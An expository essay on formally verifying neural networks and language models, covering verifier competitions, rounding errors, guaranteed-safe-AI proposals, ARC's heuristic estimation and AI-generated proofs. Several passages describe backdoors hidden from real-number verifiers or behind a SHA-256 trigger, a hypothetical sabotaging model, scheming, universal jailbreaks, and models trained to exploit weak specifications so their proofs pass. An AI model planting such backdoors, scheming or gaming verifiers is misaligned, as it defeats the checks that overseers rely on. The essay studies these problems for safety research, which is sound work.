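The difficulty of a problem depends less on the number of weights than on the number of neurons that could be either on or off, which grows with the size of both the network and the input region. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights. Some of its problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons firmly on or off, while others let all 150,528 input values change. The road-image networks are also large, but they have only five inputs. Input regions are kept small partly because larger ones leave more neurons undecided. In a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves by 0.01 millimeters or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

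Verification tools can themselves be wrong. Eight of the 13 entries in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that failed the organizers' check. The fourth-placed tool had 94 of these errors and α,β-CROWN had one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a claim that none exists usually means trusting the large, heavily optimized program that made it. Proof assistants avoid this problem by passing every proof to a small checker, and researchers have begun to do the same for networks. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the verifier Marabou can output a proof for a separate program to check, and one such checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. The competition's organizers would like to require proofs eventually, but for now most results about networks fall short of formal verification in the strict sense.

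### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Most of these tools also treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed program rounds after every step. For a GPU kernel, this meant that the output could differ slightly from the specified one. The consequences can be worse for a behavior guarantee, because someone who knows how the verifier works can exploit the difference between real and rounded arithmetic.

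Suppose a network computes u = (T + 1) − T, where T is 100,000,000 if a certain pattern appears in the image and 0 otherwise. With real numbers, u is always 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding removes the added 1 when T is this large, as in the earlier example, so u is 0 whenever the pattern is present. If the network adds 1,000 × (1 − u) to its score for "speed limit", a verifier that uses real numbers can correctly prove that this term is always zero. On the chip, the term is 1,000 when the pattern is present, so anyone who puts the pattern on a stop sign can make the network classify it as a speed limit sign.

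Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Jia and Rinard took ordinary networks that a verifier had certified as robust and developed a method to search for inputs on which the actual program gives a different label. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that certificates from real-number verifiers do not hold for the floating-point program. A tool can also report a counterexample that the running program handles correctly.

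The competition's organizers ran into this problem in practice in 2025, when the same counterexample could violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one millionth, and two tools swapped places. A tolerance creates a new problem, because a property that is true as written may be false once it is relaxed slightly. One tool could then prove the original and another refute the relaxed version, and both would count as right. For 2026 the organizers fixed one software version as the reference. A counterexample that violates the exact property on that version counts as a refutation. One that misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it doesn't count against a tool that claims to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline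 results reproducible within the competition but doesn't make them true on other systems.

A verifier can handle rounding errors in two reasonable ways. It can round every bound outward to cover whatever the chip might compute, as PyRAT, a French tool that came third in 2026, does when it runs on ordinary processors. Or it can prove that the right label leads by more than rounding could change, just as a server picks the right token if that token's lead is larger than 2ε. Both methods require knowing how the deployed program does its arithmetic, but the standard file format for networks doesn't record the order of additions, and GPU libraries may change it from one run to the next. A sound proof about a network therefore depends on guarantees about the compiler and kernels used to run it.

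### Language models

Most of these tools cannot handle language models, partly because of the models' size. Dolcetti and colleagues point out that competition networks have from a few hundred to a few million weights, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Even VGG-16 is more than a thousand times smaller than that. Attention also makes each layer harder to bound, because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and applies exponentials to them. The competition includes two transformers that classify small photographs. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to analyze. They label about 60 percent of the images correctly.

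Text also has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, such as 1/255, because no word lies partway between "safe" and "unsafe". One set of benchmarks handles this by turning text into numbers. It starts with questions such as "are you a robot?", adds many variants with typing errors and different wording, and uses a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier's task is to prove that a small classifier, with 128 neurons in its middle layer, gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the variants of a question. A company could use the classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, so a new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

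Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied how hard it is in principle to determine whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. Verifying a transformer by searching for a counterexample poses the same problem. If inputs can be arbitrarily long and the arithmetic is exact, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it correctly for every transformer. This is because a transformer can check whether its input is a correct solution to a certain kind of puzzle, and no algorithm can determine which of these puzzles have solutions.

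Real models round their numbers, which makes the verification question decidable in the cases studied. Some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard, so they are provably harder than NP-complete problems such as the one Reluplex solves. The theorem rules out a verifier that works efficiently for every transformer. As with ReLU networks, though, the worst cases may be very different from trained models, and the transformers people care about may have structure that makes them easier to verify.

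Some recent certificates cover much less. BEAVER, a tool from late 2025, takes one model, one prompt and one rule for the answer, and bounds the probability that the model's answer follows the rule. It handles only rules that, once broken, stay broken however the answer continues, such as "The answer never contains this email address." BEAVER explores possible answers token by token, starting with the most likely, and drops any branch that breaks the rule. Suppose the finished answers that follow the rule have a total probability of 0.70 and the dropped branches total 0.08. The remaining 0.22 is undecided, so the model follows the rule with a probability between 0.70 and 0.92. More computing time narrows the range. The developers applied the method to mathematical answers, leaks of private data and insecure code, and report ranges six to eight times narrower than those of simpler methods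 given the same resources.

This bounds what a language model will write without relying on sampling, but it covers only a single prompt. If a user adds a comma, the probabilities change and the calculation has to start again. A local robustness proof, by contrast, covers a continuous region around an image, which contains more inputs than anyone could list. The sabotaging model on the company's server could pass such a check on every prompt the company tries and still write the flawed password function when a customer phrases the request differently.

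Statistical certificates cover many prompts, but only by random sampling. If a model correctly handles 300 prompts drawn at random from a fixed distribution, its failure rate on that distribution is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, because a model that failed 1 percent of the time would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. This works for a model of any size. But it doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail, and that protection was supposed to be the advantage of a proof.

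### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

All these methods treat the weights as given numbers and calculate bounds from them. Programmers who verify code work out why a program is correct and turn that explanation into a proof. In 2024, Gross and colleagues tried something closer to this, to find out whether understanding a network's mechanism would make the proof shorter.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies very small transformers, with one layer and no ReLU neurons, trained to read a few whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. With four numbers there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on every one proves its exact accuracy, but the length of this proof grows exponentially with how many numbers the network reads.

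Researchers who study the internals of networks can explain how this one works. It attends most to the largest number, then copies whatever it attends to most. A proof can use this explanation to avoid trying every combination of the other numbers. If the largest number gets enough attention even when the others are as distracting as possible, the network must answer correctly, so it is enough to consider the others a few at a time. Checking every combination of three numbers takes 64³ = 262,144 cases, 64 times fewer than before. Because the proof assumes the worst about everything it doesn't examine, it guarantees a somewhat lower accuracy than the network really has.

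Gross and colleagues wrote roughly a hundred versions of such proofs. Proofs that made more use of the mechanism were consistently shorter but guaranteed less. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate account of the mechanism gave better guarantees.

The shortest proofs gave weak guarantees because of noise in the weights. Training produces a copying mechanism plus many small deviations from it with no apparent pattern. When 10,000 deviations of size s with random signs are added together, most of them cancel, and the total is typically around 100 × s. A proof that doesn't examine them individually has to allow for the case where none cancel and the total is 10,000 × s. These allowances accumulate from one step of the network to the next until the guarantee is almost useless. Examining each deviation would restore the guarantee but make the proof long again.

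In a follow-up, Gross and three other researchers applied the approach to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. For the other networks, either the explanation was incomplete or the noise was too great.

Dougherty considers the 2024 work close to a negative result because of how much computation it took. Even the efficient proofs needed computation that grew almost with the cube of the network's width, for a toy problem. They were also numerical calculations in an ordinary machine-learning library, not proofs that Lean could check. Gross and colleagues are more hopeful, but partly about a different use of proofs, which is to measure how well somebody understands a network by the proof's length and tightness.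 Researchers otherwise have to judge that understanding by looking at examples, so a proof can be useful for this even if it guarantees little.

Dougherty's conclusion seems right to me, though growth with the cube of the width is not the main reason. A width of 10,000 would require about 10¹² operations, which a current GPU does in under a second. The explanation, however, doesn't carry over. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" completely explains a one-layer network with a single task, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a large language model. The noise would also have far more steps in which to accumulate across a large language model's many layers. Finally, accuracy could be defined for the small network because taking the largest of four numbers has an exact specification.

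## Why "the model behaves well" is hard to state and prove

A claim about a model's behavior can be proved only if it can be stated as a formula, is true of the model's weights, and has a proof short enough to find and check. A claim about how often a tiny network picks the largest of four numbers can meet all three conditions. They are hard to meet for the claim "this chatbot behaves well," each for a different reason, so solving one problem doesn't solve the others.

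Take a much narrower requirement, that a model never gives instructions for making a weapon. As a formula, it might read

for every prompt x and every answer y the model can give to x: not W(y),

where W(y) means that y contains such instructions. The logic is simple, and the difficulty lies in defining W.

### Defining a harmful answer

The simplest way to define good behavior is to list forbidden strings. This definition is exact, and a server can enforce it regardless of the model's weights by searching each answer before sending it. But the same harmful instructions can be worded in too many ways to list. A passage with 30 words that each have one good synonym has 2³⁰ versions, or about a billion, and translating it or spelling every word backwards produces more. Shorter strings, such as the name of a common chemical, catch more versions but also block harmless answers to chemistry homework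 questions.

A second option is to train a classifier C on answers that people have labeled, and to define W(y) as "C flags y". This handles paraphrase much better, and the formula is still exact because C is a definite function. However, C is a network that nobody has proved correct, and proving it correct would require the definition of W that C was supposed to replace. The theorem would establish only that the model never gives an answer C flags. If developers train the model until C flags nothing, any harmful answers that remain are the ones C misses, and the training may have made those more common. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that works in normal situations can stop working once a system optimizes for it.

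People worry about weapon instructions because of what someone might do with them, so even a perfect text classifier would leave a problem. An explanation of how a bomb works can train a disposal team or help an attacker, and ten people can each ask one harmless question and combine the answers into something dangerous. A requirement that nobody gets hurt therefore concerns events outside the text, and stating it requires a model of the world, as Dickson argued for DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They consider requiring instead that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from the weights.

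### What tests of current models show

The claim that a model never gives a harmful answer is, taken literally, false for almost every language model. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a server that samples from the whole vocabulary could produce any text. But if each of the 500 tokens in a set of harmful instructions had a probability of one in a million, the whole text would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to matter. A sensible claim would put a small upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer to each prompt.

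For most models that claim is false too, because some prompts make a harmful answer likely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Safeguards have become harder to break, and the institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break those of two models released six months apart. But a proof has to cover every prompt, including those that take an expert weeks to find.

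More recent results are mixed. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models withstood attacks in July 2026 that cheaply broke the other two. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the London group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models, and all but two of the models gave information useful for attacks or weapons.

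The few models that passed might satisfy the claim, but passing a limited test is weak evidence that they do. Even if the 627 requests were a random sample, refusing all of them would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.48 percent. A model could still fail on almost 4,800 of every million such requests.

If some prompt makes the model give a harmful answer, it is impossible to prove that the model never gives one, and a better prover can at most find that prompt sooner. Finding it is useful because the developers can then retrain the model and try again. However, they could also make the claim true by training the model to refuse everything. A useful theorem must therefore also require good answers to legitimate questions, and good answers are even harder to define than harmful ones.

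### Why a true claim may lack a short proof

A programmer's proof is short because a program usually works for a few reasons that apply to every input. Even if a learned function satisfies the formula, there may be no comparably short explanation of why it does.

One reason is that most large tables of numbers can't be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by that much. Trained weights are not random strings, and engineers can often store them in a quarter of the space with little change in behavior. But a model that can give the birthdays of a million people has to contain roughly 8.5 million bits of information about them, because no formula predicts birthdays. In principle, the training program, its data and its random numbers also describe the weights, but they only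 let us compute the weights again and don't explain why the resulting model would never help an attacker.

A long description does not by itself require a long proof. Proving that a network never overflows, for example, takes only a simple sum over the weights. Computers could also handle a proof that used each of a trillion weights a few times. Proofs become difficult when a claim depends on how the weights interact. The number of cases can then multiply from layer to layer, or, as in the compact proofs about tiny transformers, allowances for unexplained noise can add up until the guarantee is useless.

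Some true claims appear to have no practical proof at all. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. Suppose a network misbehaves only when the prompt contains a 128-bit password whose SHA-256 value equals h, and someone picked h at random. There are 2¹²⁸ passwords and 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance that any password works is about

2¹²⁸ / 2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

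The network almost certainly never misbehaves, but nobody knows how to prove it without trying essentially all the passwords. If someone instead computed h from a password of their own, the network would look the same but have a working backdoor. The problem extends beyond this thought experiment. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on planting backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

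### Estimating behavior without proving it

The figure of 3 × 10⁻³⁹ is a good estimate but not a proof. In a similar example, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) argues that, unless someone offers a further argument, it is reasonable to guess that the first half of a SHA-256 output is equally likely to be larger or smaller than the second half. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wants to make this kind of reasoning as exact as proof and apply it to neural networks.

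*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it follows formal rules, but its conclusion is uncertain, and a further argument can overturn it. The default is to assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), an estimator given no arguments about a neural network should treat the weights as random, and arguments that explain the network's structure should then improve the estimate.

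The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the potential gain. Suppose a second network checks a model's answers for catastrophic behavior, and it raises the alarm only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one answer in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of an alarm is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring this probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about three million. A proof that uses only those three probabilities can't guarantee a bound below 10⁻⁶, because the conditions might always occur together. The heuristic estimate is a trillion times lower because it assumes the conditions are independent, and it will be badly wrong if they aren't.

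The center's main technique describes how a whole range of inputs spreads through the network, without running any particular input. For example, in the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, if both inputs independently follow a standard bell curve, their difference follows a bell curve with variance 2. The average of ReLU over that curve is 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the two neurons together give an average output of 2/√π, or about 1.13, which is the exact answer. In deeper networks the values no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the average, the spread, the correlations and finally the departures from a bell curve.

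*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested this on plain networks with random weights and up to 256 neurons per layer. On networks with two hidden layers, the best methods had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same amount of arithmetic. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30 percent, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event.

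Safety depends on rare events. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests in 2026 would almost never trigger the abnormal behavior, even though every user would trigger it in 2032.

All of these networks had random weights, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues name trained networks as a key open problem. Their method assumes that the weights contain no hidden pattern, but training is meant to create patterns. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on networks much simpler than a language model, with a single, very wide hidden layer and only the last set of weights trained. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) acknowledges that nobody can predict from the inner workings of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple math problems, and that all anyone can do is run it and count.

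Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, presents the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network was, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of reaching the center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the search is difficult because the explanation has to cover any scheming by the model, meaning hidden plans that it acts on only later, even though these don't affect its performance in training. The search also has to avoid wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect performance either. Someone at the center later claimed that it had much clearer answers in 2026, but the published results don't yet test them on a model that could scheme.

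Heuristic arguments mainly address the need for a short proof, by giving up certainty. They still need a definition of catastrophe, and the center concedes that a model smarter than the network that checks it could learn to fool that network. A formal proof can be checked without trusting its author. Heuristic arguments may lose this major advantage, because the center doesn't require its estimator to be able to confirm an explanation. In the SHA-256 example, the estimate depends on whether someone picked h at random, which can't be determined from h alone, so using the estimate would require trusting a record of how the network was made.

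### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, offer the strongest reply to these problems, which they call "guaranteed safe AI". In this approach, a world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

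For example, suppose a network decides each minute whether to charge a battery, which must never get hotter than 60 degrees. The world model is that charging raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees a minute and that a resting battery doesn't heat up. The specification is that the temperature stays at or below 60. The verifier only has to prove that the network never charges the battery at temperatures from 58 to 60. Below 58, a minute of charging can't take the battery past 60, and from 58 to 60 it rests. By induction, a battery that starts at or below 60 stays there. Existing tools could easily prove that the network never charges in that range, because its input is a single number and the range is small.

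This claim meets all three conditions because the domain is narrow. Engineers know what the input means, a network can be trained to satisfy the requirement, and the proof is a few lines plus a small calculation. The remaining risk is that the world model is wrong, as it would be if someone left the battery in the sun. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. That helps, but someone then has to show that the monitor detects those signs in time and that the backup is safe outside the conditions the first proof assumed.

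The same approach gets much harder when the surroundings include people. The paper suggests that the world model allow each person a set of possible actions, and that the proof cover all of them. This can work for a car, which can keep enough distance to stop for a pedestrian running at any human speed. It works badly for a chatbot, because if the set includes everything a reader might do with a chemistry lesson, some of those actions are harmful and the verifier has to reject the lesson. Narrowing the set would require predicting what readers will do, and the paper acknowledges that an accurate model of human behavior would itself be a very general AI.

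One of the researchers' answers to the objection that the world is too complex is that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten people, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to be right about every action it approves.

The paper's examples vary widely in difficulty. Some of the most practical are machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. These guarantees are about infrastructure and need no definition of harm. One of the hardest examples is an AI that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below some bound, which needs a model of how molecules cause disease.

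The verifier can avoid long proofs about weights by acting as a gatekeeper that checks each output. The paper adds that a world model may be much simpler than a skilled system that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays well. This helps, but a short world model doesn't guarantee short proofs. The rules of chess make it easy to check that a move is legal, but proving that the move doesn't lose can take a search through more positions than any computer could examine. Safety claims about long-term effects are more like proving that a move doesn't lose than checking that it's legal.

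### Bounds on probability

Guaranteed safe AI doesn't always require certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee, and the levels above it include various kinds of testing. Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 is a proof that people can read and check. They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. A certificate that limits the probability of a model breaking a rule when it answers a particular prompt would reach level 9, but only for that prompt.

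Such bounds make it easier for a claim to be true, since "at most one failure in a billion" can hold where "never" doesn't. They can also allow for errors in the world model. The paper notes that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the battery, an ε of one in a million per minute sounds excellent, but over the 525,600 minutes in a year it guarantees only

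(1 − 0.000001)⁵²⁵⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The real risk may be far lower, because most errors in the model would do no harm. But to guarantee 99.9 percent for the year, ε would have to be about two in a billion, and that number has to come from experience with batteries, not from a proof.

For a chatbot, the claim must also specify which prompts the probability covers. Suppose a certain phrase bypasses a model's safeguards and appears in one ordinary prompt in a trillion. A bound of one failure in a trillion might be correct until someone posts the phrase online. A bound that holds separately for every prompt doesn't depend on how often people use the phrase, but the phrase makes that bound false. Averaging over prompts makes the claim easier to satisfy only by assuming something about which prompts people will send.

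### Specifications drafted by AI

AI could also help state the requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose specifications, criticize them and find cases where two drafts disagree. Suppose a company wants a rule for who may read the payroll. One draft allows anyone on the finance team, and another allows anyone whose manager is on the team. An AI could point out that only the second draft gives access to a contractor on loan to finance. Choosing between the drafts in this case is much easier for a person than spotting the problem in a page of logic.

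However, this comparison doesn't reveal a mistake that both drafts share. If both let in Dana, who left in March, there is no disagreement to alert the reviewers. A second AI that criticizes the drafts might bring up former employees, but the reviewers still have to recognize the right answer. They usually can for payroll, but for weapon instructions they would have to judge whether a particular explanation of chemistry would help an attacker too much, and experts may disagree or not know.

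The paper proposes building large specifications out of parts that an AI writes and people check. This reduces the work of writing formulas, but someone must also check that the parts mean the right thing together. For example, one part might forbid giving complete instructions in a single answer, and another might forbid helping users who state a harmful purpose. Both could be sensible, but a user who gave no purpose and asked for one step at a time could still get the complete instructions without the model violating either part.

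## What AI proving skill changes for each kind

Language models have quickly become good at finding proofs once somebody has written a specification. In software verification, finding proofs has usually been most of the work. Trained networks are hard to verify mostly for other reasons, so the same skill makes much less difference there.

### Wrong guesses are cheap

Suppose a programmer rewrites the access function `allowed` as a loop that examines the rules one at a time and counts them with i. A tool like Dafny needs an invariant for the loop. A language model might first suggest "i is less than the length of the list". Dafny rejects this because i equals the length after the last rule. The model then suggests "i is at most the length of the list". This is true but doesn't show that the function's answer is right, so the proof still fails. On its third attempt, the model adds "and none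 of the first i rules is the pair in question", and the proof succeeds.

The two bad suggestions take up a few seconds. Donaldson describes a language model in this role as "a tireless, fallible generator of candidates". As long as the checker works, the model's mistakes can waste time and computing power but can't get a false theorem accepted. Few other uses of language models have this advantage. Checking a summary of a long contract, for example, can take nearly as long as writing the summary.

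### Results on seL4

The proofs about the operating-system kernel seL4 are a good test of AI proving skill because experts wrote them for a real system. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 26,000 of a set of 29,125 theorems from that project. The model suggests the next step of a proof, given the available assumptions and what remains to be shown.

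Their system searches for a proof as a chess program searches for a move. At each position the model suggests 128 steps, and the proof assistant Isabelle tries them. Ordinary software repairs some of the failed steps, for instance by replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with the most similar real one. It also discards positions for which it finds a counterexample. The search then continues from the most promising positions. If it runs out of attempts, an older tool called Sledgehammer, which passes goals to automatic solvers, tries to finish the proof.

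The system proved 77.6 percent of the test theorems. An earlier system based on GPT-4 had proved 20 percent of an easier set, and another had proved less than 10 percent. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 percent of the new test theorems, which makes it a tougher comparison than the earlier language models. The seL4 proofs are public, so the model may have been exposed to some of them before. But its proofs mostly differed from the experts', especially the long ones, and it still proved about 70 percent of theorems from parts of the project that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

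For 241 theorems that the model never proved, the researchers logged 7.77 million attempted steps. Isabelle rejected about 70 percent of these steps, most often because the model had cited a lemma that didn't exist.

He and colleagues also report that the system would reduce the work of writing proofs by 71.1 percent. They estimated this by giving it the opening lines of an expert's proof and checking whether it could finish the proof. No experts took part, and lines of proof are only a rough measure of hours. The average counts every theorem equally, although most have short proofs. The system proved only about 20 percent of theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines, and the theorems it proved without help account for 36.2 percent of all lines of proof.

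People had also already divided the seL4 proof into thousands of theorems and stated each one. Choosing those statements was probably much of the intellectual work, and the experiment doesn't measure it. Still, the search was strikingly cheap compared with the original proof, which took 20 person-years. In one version that used a commercial model, the search cost about $4.10 per theorem, so one attempt at all 29,125 would cost about $120,000. That version proved only about half of a sample of 200 theorems.

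### Whole verified programs

A harder task is to write both the program and its proof from only a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc and colleagues, contains 12,504 specifications. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny automates more of the proof than Lean does.

But the tasks differed across the three languages, which could explain part of the difference in results. *AlgoVeri* (2026) uses the same 77 classical algorithms in each language, with identical requirements. Leading models succeeded on 40.3 percent in Dafny, 24.7 percent in Verus and 7.8 percent in Lean. The languages rank in the same order as before, but the lower success rates show how much the results depend on the choice of problems. Letting the model read the error messages and try again helped a lot, tripling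 Gemini 3's success rate in Dafny.

These percentages also go out of date quickly. According to *A benchmark for vericoding*, the success rate on an established set of Dafny problems rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

The evidence for larger programs is mixed. With minimal human guidance, a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved key properties of it. But *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports weak preliminary results on proofs from a real cryptography library, where each theorem depends on many others in the same project.

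Tan's master's thesis, which Max Tegmark supervised, also shows how a model can pass verification without doing the intended task. Tan trained models to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted the result. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. After Tan removed tasks with weak specifications and let the models make several attempts, training raised the success rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

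A verifier can work correctly and still accept a program whose specification is incomplete. A person who writes a sorting program knows what sorting is for and will usually notice if the specification is missing something, but a system trained only to get proofs accepted has no reason to point this out. People therefore have to read specifications more carefully as AI takes over the proofs.

### Four limits of scale

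Donaldson blames the limited use of formal verification on four problems of scale, and thinks AI can help a great deal with three of them.

The first problem is that proofs are long. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects which suggests that a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, so a statement twice as long needs about four times as much proof. Progress is also hard to predict. A small lemma may turn out to need an extra assumption, which the team must then add to every theorem that depends on it. This work suits a language model well because it is tedious and easy to check.

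Making tools work on real code is another problem. Researchers often demonstrate a method on a simplified language, but real code has macros, libraries in several languages and elaborate build systems. Adapting a tool to these takes months of programming that earns academics little credit. With AI, this programming takes much less work, at least for prototypes, and Donaldson thinks researchers now have little excuse for avoiding it.

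Teams are hard to scale because few people know how to use proof assistants, and because a small change by one programmer can break a colleague's proof. Donaldson had never used Lean before, but with AI's help he made rapid progress and completed a sizeable proof in it. He guesses that with AI there will be fewer deep experts, and many more people who know just enough to be productive.

The remaining problem is the difficulty of the algorithms, such as the exponential growth in the number of states a model checker must search. As Donaldson puts it, "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller". AI can help with the side effects, for example by adjusting a solver's settings when an update breaks a proof that used to work, but he doubts that it changes the underlying difficulty.

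Donaldson doesn't discuss neural network verification, but most of it belongs under this last problem. Tools like α,β-CROWN already run without human help. In the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases to check, so a tool that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more undecided neurons.

Finding proofs about software is also intractable in general, but AI does it anyway. Donaldson explains this by arguing that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving one of the hardest search problems. This makes sense when someone designed the program and there is an argument for why it works, but there may be no such argument for a trained network.

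### Programs that keep changing

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published a famous attack on program verification, in which they wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." They thought a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years on a proof if the software stayed the same. But people constantly modify real programs, and the three saw no reason why verifying the new version should be easier than verifying the old one.

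Experience with seL4 partly supports this objection, since one new feature took about a person-year to re-verify. However, Donaldson points to growing evidence that language models are good at repairing proofs. If they can keep the proofs up to date largely by themselves, the objection is much weaker.

How much work people still have to do depends on the kind of change. Suppose a programmer speeds up `allowed` by sorting the rules and searching them the way you look up a word in a dictionary. The function must still return true exactly when the pair is on the list, so the specification doesn't change. An AI can replace the old proof with a completely different one, and nobody has to read it. But if the company decides that suspended employees should lose access, the specification has to change too. Somebody must then decide whether a suspended manager can still approve expenses and check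 that the new formula matches that decision. AI can repair the proof in minutes, but its proving skill doesn't make the decision any faster.

Proof repair does little for neural networks. Retraining a network may change every weight, but developers can rerun the verifier without expert labor. The verifier may still fail on the new network for the same reasons as before.

### How much cheaper verification gets

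Making proofs cheaper lowers the cost of a project only in proportion to how much of the project is proof. If proofs are a fraction p of the work and AI removes a fraction c of that part, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p × c)

times cheaper. In CompCert, the verified C compiler, 32,000 of the 42,000 lines are proof, so p is 32/42, or about 0.76. The following figures are only illustrative. They treat every line as equally expensive, and they apply savings measured on seL4 to a different project.

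| What AI saves | CompCert becomes cheaper by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 36.2 percent of the proof (the share of lines that the seL4 system proved alone) | 1.4 |
| 71.1 percent of the proof (the estimated saving with expert help) | 2.2 |
| All of the proof | 4.2 |
| All of the proof and the compiler's own code | 10.5 |

In the last row, AI also writes the 6,000 lines of compiler code. This is safe because the proof covers that code no matter who writes it. The remaining 4,000 lines define the meaning of the languages involved. They are part of the specification, and a proof can't show that they match what people wanted.

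The potential savings look somewhat better when measured in person-years than in lines. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years and proving it took about 20, so if the proofs had required no human work, the project would have taken about a tenth of the effort. By either measure, the savings are large enough to make verification practical for many programs that take too much work to verify today. Keystone is trying to prove a fast server for language models correct in the hope of savings this large.

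The calculation doesn't apply to the claim that a chatbot is harmless, because nobody can prove that claim, even with AI, until somebody writes it as a formula.

Making proofs easier to write also makes little difference for networks with a good specification. The engineers' requirements for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks are precise, and existing tools already settle all of them automatically. For networks, then, a proof is usually either automatic already or out of reach for reasons other than labor.

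### Where proving skill helps with networks

AI can still improve network verification in several ways. The most straightforward is to make the tools trustworthy, since most entries in the 2026 competition made at least one error. These tools are ordinary software, so a proof that one of them never accepts a false claim would be an infrastructure guarantee, which AI is getting good at producing. It may be easier to leave the fast tool unverified and verify only a small checker for its proofs, like the one that already exists for Marabou.

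AI could also speed up research on better bounds. A researcher with an idea for a new bound has to prove that it always holds and then write fast code to test whether it is useful. Donaldson notes that language models make this code easier to write and can increasingly help prove that the idea is sound.

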